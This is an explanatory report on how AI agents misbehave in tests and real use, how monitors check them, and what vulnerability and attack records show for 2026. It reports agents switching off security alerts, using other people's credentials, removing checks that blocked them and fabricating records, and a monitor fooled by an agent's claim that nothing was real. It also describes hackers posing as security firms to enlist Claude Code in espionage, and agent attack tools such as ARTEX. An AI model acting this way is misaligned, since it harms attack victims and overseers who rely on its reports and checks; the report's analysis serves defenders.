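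The choice of test tasks also affected which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. The company had trained two versions, one without some of the training in accepting failure when a task is impossible. That version scored slightly worse on the alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and employees found it more useful, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the training a mistake. Its tests had never included a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality.

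### What monitored use can add

Developers who observe real use don't have to guess which tasks people will set. In staged deployment, a developer releases a model to a small group, checks what its agents do and widens access if the results are good. If monitors reliably checked 300,000 independent runs and found no incident, the incident rate for that group would probably be below one in 100,000. The result might not hold for everyone else, because early users may be careful experts, and later ones may connect the agent to tools that nobody in the first group used.

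Real use also produces situations a test designer might not think of. Infobae recounts a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent applied this to notifications from the monitoring system and switched off security alerts. OpenAI combines such observations with fixed tests and auditing agents that search for failures. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user.

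The evidence so far is weaker than the volume of data suggests. After finding the fourth breach, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. The sources it named included hacking tests, other evaluations and training, so the search provides little evidence about customers' sessions. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but how reassuring that is depends on how much anyone has looked.

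A monitor can also make the same mistake as the agent. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 breach. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because it accepted the agent's written reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. By contrast, the monitor caught the internal research model's breach only because that model had written about the harm it was doing. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both breaches.

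Monitors that check commands before they run can prevent harm as well as count it. The check in Claude Code's auto mode would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's, perhaps because the research model's attack looked like a normal exercise. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three sessions within the first 7,000 tokens, mainly because the instructions described a hacking exercise. The classifiers would not have that early signal if an agent started from an ordinary programming task.

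## What public records show about attacks and harm

A developer can monitor its own customers' agents, but criminals can run open-weight models that nobody monitors. Evidence of harm done with those models has to come from public records of vulnerabilities, attacks and breaches. For 2026, those records show a very large rise in known vulnerabilities and a smaller, less certain rise in attacks that use them.

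### From capability to harm

An agent that can exploit the leaky customer-list program harms nobody until five conditions hold.

1. Someone has access to a capable agent whose safeguards are off or easy to get round.
2. That person intends an attack, or the agent starts one without permission, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.
3. A company runs the vulnerable program where the agent can reach it.
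4. The company's defences fail to block the agent or expel it in time.
5. The agent takes, changes or destroys something that matters to somebody.

Suppose attackers aim their agents at 10,000 companies, 5 per cent of which run the vulnerable program. If the agents can exploit it 60 per cent of the time and defences fail half the time, the attackers breach 150 companies (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5). A better model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time raises the number to 225. But if more companies install the fix and only 1 per cent remain exposed, the attackers breach 45, even with the better model.

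In this invented example, an exploit benchmark measures only the 60 per cent, and only on targets the evaluators chose. A cyber range with defenders adds some evidence about the fourth condition, and a propensity test shows how often agents start attacks unprompted in the test setting. No sandbox test can show how many criminals have a capable agent or how many companies have not installed a fix.

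Scores can also exaggerate harm. When Riegler and colleagues tried to get harmful instructions from Claude Sonnet 4, an automated judge counted 40 per cent of the attempts as successes, but a human reader found no usable harmful content in any of them.

### More than twice as many known vulnerabilities

Each entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities is called a CVE record. Lbath and colleagues compared the catalogue as of 31 October 2026 with records of fixes and attacks.

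| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 (2025) | 89,749 |
| Records that name an AI system as finder | 268 (all of 2025) | 2,290 (to October) |
| Share rated Critical or High | 46% (2025) | 56% (July to October) |
| Median time from report to fix | 96 to 119 days each year since 2016 | Same range |
| Median time from CVE record to listed attack | 2 to 5 days each year since 2022 | Same range |

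Records that name an AI system account for only about 4 per cent of the increase. The true share is not yet known, but it is probably much higher, because most records do not name the tool that found the flaw. Cloud companies also often request no record when they fix flaws that AI finds in their own services, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

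More vulnerability records do not necessarily mean more danger. Six organisations issued two thirds of the additional records, and some of these organisations assign records automatically. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers, warned that automatic assignment can inflate the count. The Linux kernel had about 5,000 records between January 2025 and August 2026, but GTIG saw no attack that used a zero-day in the kernel.

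The rise in severity is harder to dismiss, because it also appears when Lbath and colleagues compare the same issuers and the same types of flaw. They count a flaw as Critical or High if it scores at least 7 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale. However, a CVSS base score doesn't measure how likely anyone is to exploit a flaw. GTIG uses its own risk rating and classes only about 3 per cent of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 as High.

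Severe flaws that were at least ten years old also became known 6 to 11 times as often in July to October 2026 as in 2025. This fits the evidence that agents can find flaws in code that experts had already searched. But Lbath and colleagues could determine the age of only 2 to 3 per cent of the flaws outside the Linux kernel.

People who had never been credited with finding a vulnerability earned 70 per cent of the finder credits in 2026, up from 51 per cent in 2025. Before that, their share had fallen every year since 2022. If newcomers can now find vulnerabilities, that probably includes people who intend to exploit them.

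### Time to fix

The fix times come from 1,417 advisories published by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes vulnerability reports to software vendors and gives them 120 days to respond. None of the advisories credits an AI system, so the sample can show whether the surge has slowed work on other reports, but not how vendors treat AI findings. The median fix time rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, but this is based on only six weeks of data and 28 fixes.

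The median time to fix bugs that outsiders reported in Google's Chrome browser was 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that name an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days.

These medians include only flaws that were fixed. Suppose a maintainer fixes ten reported flaws a month, each after about 100 days, and then starts to receive 50 reports a month. If she still fixes ten and never fixes the rest, the median stays at about 100 days while 40 more flaws go unfixed every month.

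Something like this seems to happen with reports that finders send in bulk to maintainers of other people's software.

| Programme | How reports reach the maintainer | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz (2021) | Part of the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Project Zero (2019–2021) | Selected individually | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Selected individually | 87 | 94% |
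| syzbot (2019–2023) | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW (June 2025) | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

OSS-Fuzz, Project Zero and syzbot all predate language models that find vulnerabilities, so the problem with bulk reports is older than those models. The table shows that finding thousands of flaws in other people's code has so far led to far fewer fixes. It doesn't prove that a maintainer would fix the same report more often if it arrived alone, because the programmes' reports differ in severity and accuracy, and maintainers have had less time to deal with the newest ones.

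### Time to attack

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. For vulnerabilities that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median time from record to listing has stayed at 2 to 5 days since 2022. Each year, CISA listed 24 to 30 per cent of these vulnerabilities on or before the day of the record, with no trend.

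The 2026 figure covers only records published up to mid-July, because Lbath and colleagues required at least 104 days of follow-up. It therefore excludes flaws disclosed in the autumn, when agencies began to report more attacks by AI agents.

By other measures, attacks are coming sooner. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, reports that the mean time from a patch to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 days in 2023. That drop came before language models were finding flaws in real software. For 2025 Mandiant estimates −7 days, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch on average. An adviser at the security company Recorded Future puts the average time to exploit a flaw at 72 hours in 2025 and 24 hours in 2026, according to The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026).

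Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of average. If attackers first exploit four flaws 1, 3, 4 and 5 days after disclosure, and a fifth 60 days before it, the median is 3 days but the mean is −9.4 days. A few long-running zero-day attacks can therefore turn the mean negative even if the typical flaw takes as long to exploit as before.

In 2026, the first public exploit code appeared a median of 5 days after the record, compared with 1 to 2 days in earlier years. Much of this code does not work. For example, hundreds of broken exploits appeared online after PHP's maintainers fixed two flaws in October, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

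GTIG counts exploited vulnerabilities, however long it took attackers to exploit them. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that GTIG counted 141 from January to August 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate. Attackers exploited about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. The Business Times, however, reported in late July that CISA's catalogue showed no rise.

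GTIG thinks most of the growth came from n-days, flaws that are already public, and that AI tools may help attackers turn patches into exploits. Zero-day attacks rose only from 8 to 11 a month, although there were 22 in August. ITPro quotes Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, who says the rise may be small because models aren't yet good enough to find many important zero-days, or because attackers are finding them and keeping them secret. He thinks secrecy is less likely, because so many defenders are searching too.

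In one case, attackers exploited a flaw that a defensive AI agent had found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups had done so within a week. The case shows that a defender's discovery can help attackers. It doesn't show that AI made them faster, because four days is within the usual range. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) treats such cases as an early indicator, not an established trend.

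### Two explanations for the steady attack times

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations. Defenders may have handled more findings, and more severe ones, without slowing down. Alternatively, attackers may not yet use these systems at scale, or may use them in ways the catalogues don't record.

The catalogues could miss many attacks. CISA lists a vulnerability once, whether attackers use it against one company or 10,000. An attack that uses a stolen password, or that targets a portal a bank wrote for itself, may involve no CVE record. The number of victims could therefore rise while the catalogue and the attack times stay the same.

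### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese-sponsored group. The hackers got Claude Code to take part by claiming to work for legitimate security companies and describing the tasks as defensive tests. According to Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*, the agents attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, but did not succeed in every case.

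Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. If people did the remaining 10 to 20 per cent, the same staff could handle five to ten times as much of it. The real gain was probably smaller, because the agents sometimes presented public information as a discovery or reported other false results, and the hackers had to check everything. The estimate also covers only tactical work.

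### Misuse in 2026

The first criminal zero-day exploit that Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) believes was built by AI became public in May. It bypassed the second login check in a web-based administration tool. The criminals planned to use it widely, but their own errors probably interfered, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

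In another case, an attacker who had broken into a company's cloud account used agents to steal thousands of other organisations' credentials in under six hours. The agents handled scanning, errors and changes of internet address without further help. Even so, Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in September GTIG had not yet seen criminals use a fully autonomous attack system.

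By November, GTIG had evidence of an AI agent that could turn a patch into an attack without human help. It found a server running exploit_agent, a system that compares a web application's code before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it. The server also held stolen data and ordinary break-in scripts, so it is unclear from the data how many victims the agents had attacked by themselves. A comment in the configuration described the system as a pilot.

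Attackers also steal access to models. GTIG considers the cost of the best models one of the main barriers to criminal use, and attackers avoid that cost by running up charges on other people's accounts. In the worst cases Mandiant handled, victims' bills reached $1 million.

### ARTEX

The most widely documented tool is ARTEX, a free harness for security testing that a developer published in July 2026. It turns an operator's instructions into tasks for several agents and works with models from many companies. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been misusing it since at least August and that some had gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim.

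Most of the attackers' copies of ARTEX used Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek's cheap Flash family, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Restricting the best American models would not have stopped these attacks. The developer took ARTEX down in October, but copies are still circulating.

Reports of ARTEX attacks often mix attempts with successes. Infosecurity Magazine writes that a compromise at ConnectWise, a backup provider, gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* says this number counts attempted sign-ins. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports at least 162 confirmed compromises, or about 7 per cent of that number. A Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than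 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, or roughly 4 per cent.

Attacks that rarely succeed can still cause serious harm when each attempt is cheap. Lbath and colleagues cite a report by Gambit Security of agents that broke into hundreds of online retailers for $25 a target. At that price, an attacker who succeeded 4 per cent of the time would pay about $625 per victim ($25 / 0.04). In South Korea, one attacker who combined ARTEX with Claude Code exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. Police there also arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations that yielded about 8.2 million records.

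People were still involved in these campaigns. The NDTV report *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes an operation in which 44 agents ran the same series of checks on at least 19 organisations. Nicholas Butts of Microsoft says in the report that attackers still get in through years-old vulnerabilities and then use AI to work faster and on a larger scale. He considers AI far behind the best human hackers.

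### What the cases leave uncertain

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September, mostly through familiar weaknesses. This supports the view that the catalogues are missing a change. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* warns against drawing the same conclusion from other figures. South Korea's regulator counted 40 hacking incidents at financial companies in about five weeks, but it did not establish that AI was behind all of them. Researchers also found 1,600 ARTEX consoles online, but that count doesn't show how many criminals use the tool.

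Agents' claims are also hard to verify. Amazon recorded agents attacking its decoy systems in October and early November, but it could not confirm what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere.

Spain's data protection agency is investigating what may be the first data breach by an AI agent reported to it. Townsend (2026) writes in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* that the agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and reached personal data.

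In December, US officials told The New York Times that they suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX against systems at the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained particularly sensitive information. China denies involvement.

According to Lbath and colleagues, no source yet attributes a measurable share of all intrusions to AI agents. The cases show that criminals and spies use agents successfully, but not that agents have raised the total number of intrusions.

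### Why defenders might gain more

In 2026 the number of CVE records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while the number from third parties rose 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues infer that owners of code have gained the most so far from using AI to find vulnerabilities. A company can scan its own code before anyone else sees a flaw, fix it and send the fix to every user, while an outsider who finds the same flaw has to wait for the company to act.

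According to The Business Times, Google fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome update in July, compared with 11 in a similar update a year earlier. Google itself had found 401 of the 433.

Defenders can also make software less prone to flaws. Memory errors fell from 76 per cent of vulnerabilities in the Android platform in 2019 to below 20 per cent in 2025, largely because Google wrote new code in safer programming languages. In the remote-login program OpenSSH, one vendor used a language model to remove a fifth of the code that an outsider could reach without logging in, which left attackers less code to exploit.

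### Why attackers might gain more

A patch protects a computer only after someone installs it, and until then attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. Mythos Preview has turned public patches into browser exploits within hours. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six versions of Firefox from information that was public when each version came out. Open-weight models trail the best models by months, so restricting access to the best models gives defenders only a short time to prepare.

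Many organisations install updates slowly. Lbath and colleagues cite research that found a patch for ordinary office software could take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of a company's machines. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

If attackers take E days to turn a patch into an exploit and a company takes D days to install it, the company is exposed for D − E days, or not at all if it installs the patch before the exploit is ready.

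| Days until attackers have an exploit | Exposure if the company updates after 30 days | Exposure if it updates after 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 days | None |
| 5 | 25 days | 2 days |
| 1 | 29 days | 6 days |

Updating within a week used to protect a company completely from an exploit that took attackers 20 days to develop, but it no longer does when they need only one day. Faster updates are still the better remedy, because even then a company that updates within a week is exposed for about a fifth as long as the slow one.

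Both arguments are probably right, but about different organisations. A browser maker that owns its code and updates it automatically is likely to gain, while a hospital with an old supplier portal and no security team is likely to lose, especially since the FBI finds ARTEX particularly effective against neglected systems. Widely used software could therefore become safer while the total number of victims rises.

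### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Decoy systems could show whether attackers are using agents on a large scale. If researchers kept the same decoys online for a year, they could count both successful and failed attacks and compare the total with the number of confirmed break-ins at real companies.

- If neither attacks nor break-ins rise, attackers are probably not yet using agents at scale.
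- If attacks rise but break-ins do not, defenders are keeping up.
- If both rise while CISA's list stays flat, the catalogues are missing the change.

Lbath and colleagues also want CVE records to name the tool that found each flaw. Investigators could likewise name the tool used in each intrusion. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* describes the bursts of activity that agents leave as an opening for defenders. These bursts could also help investigators identify agents, though quieter agents would be harder to count.

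To find out whether attackers or defenders gain more, researchers could track break-ins separately for companies that install updates within a week and those that take months. They could also scan the same code repeatedly with better models. If each scan finds fewer severe flaws, defenders are using up the supply of such flaws. Lbath and colleagues see no sign of that yet in the code whose age they know.

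Defences also need to be tested against attackers who use language models. None of the evidence behind the 15 measures that Lbath and colleagues graded comes from such a test. The ranges with AI defenders described earlier are a start, but a company choosing between faster updates and better monitoring still has to rely on results against older kinds of attack.
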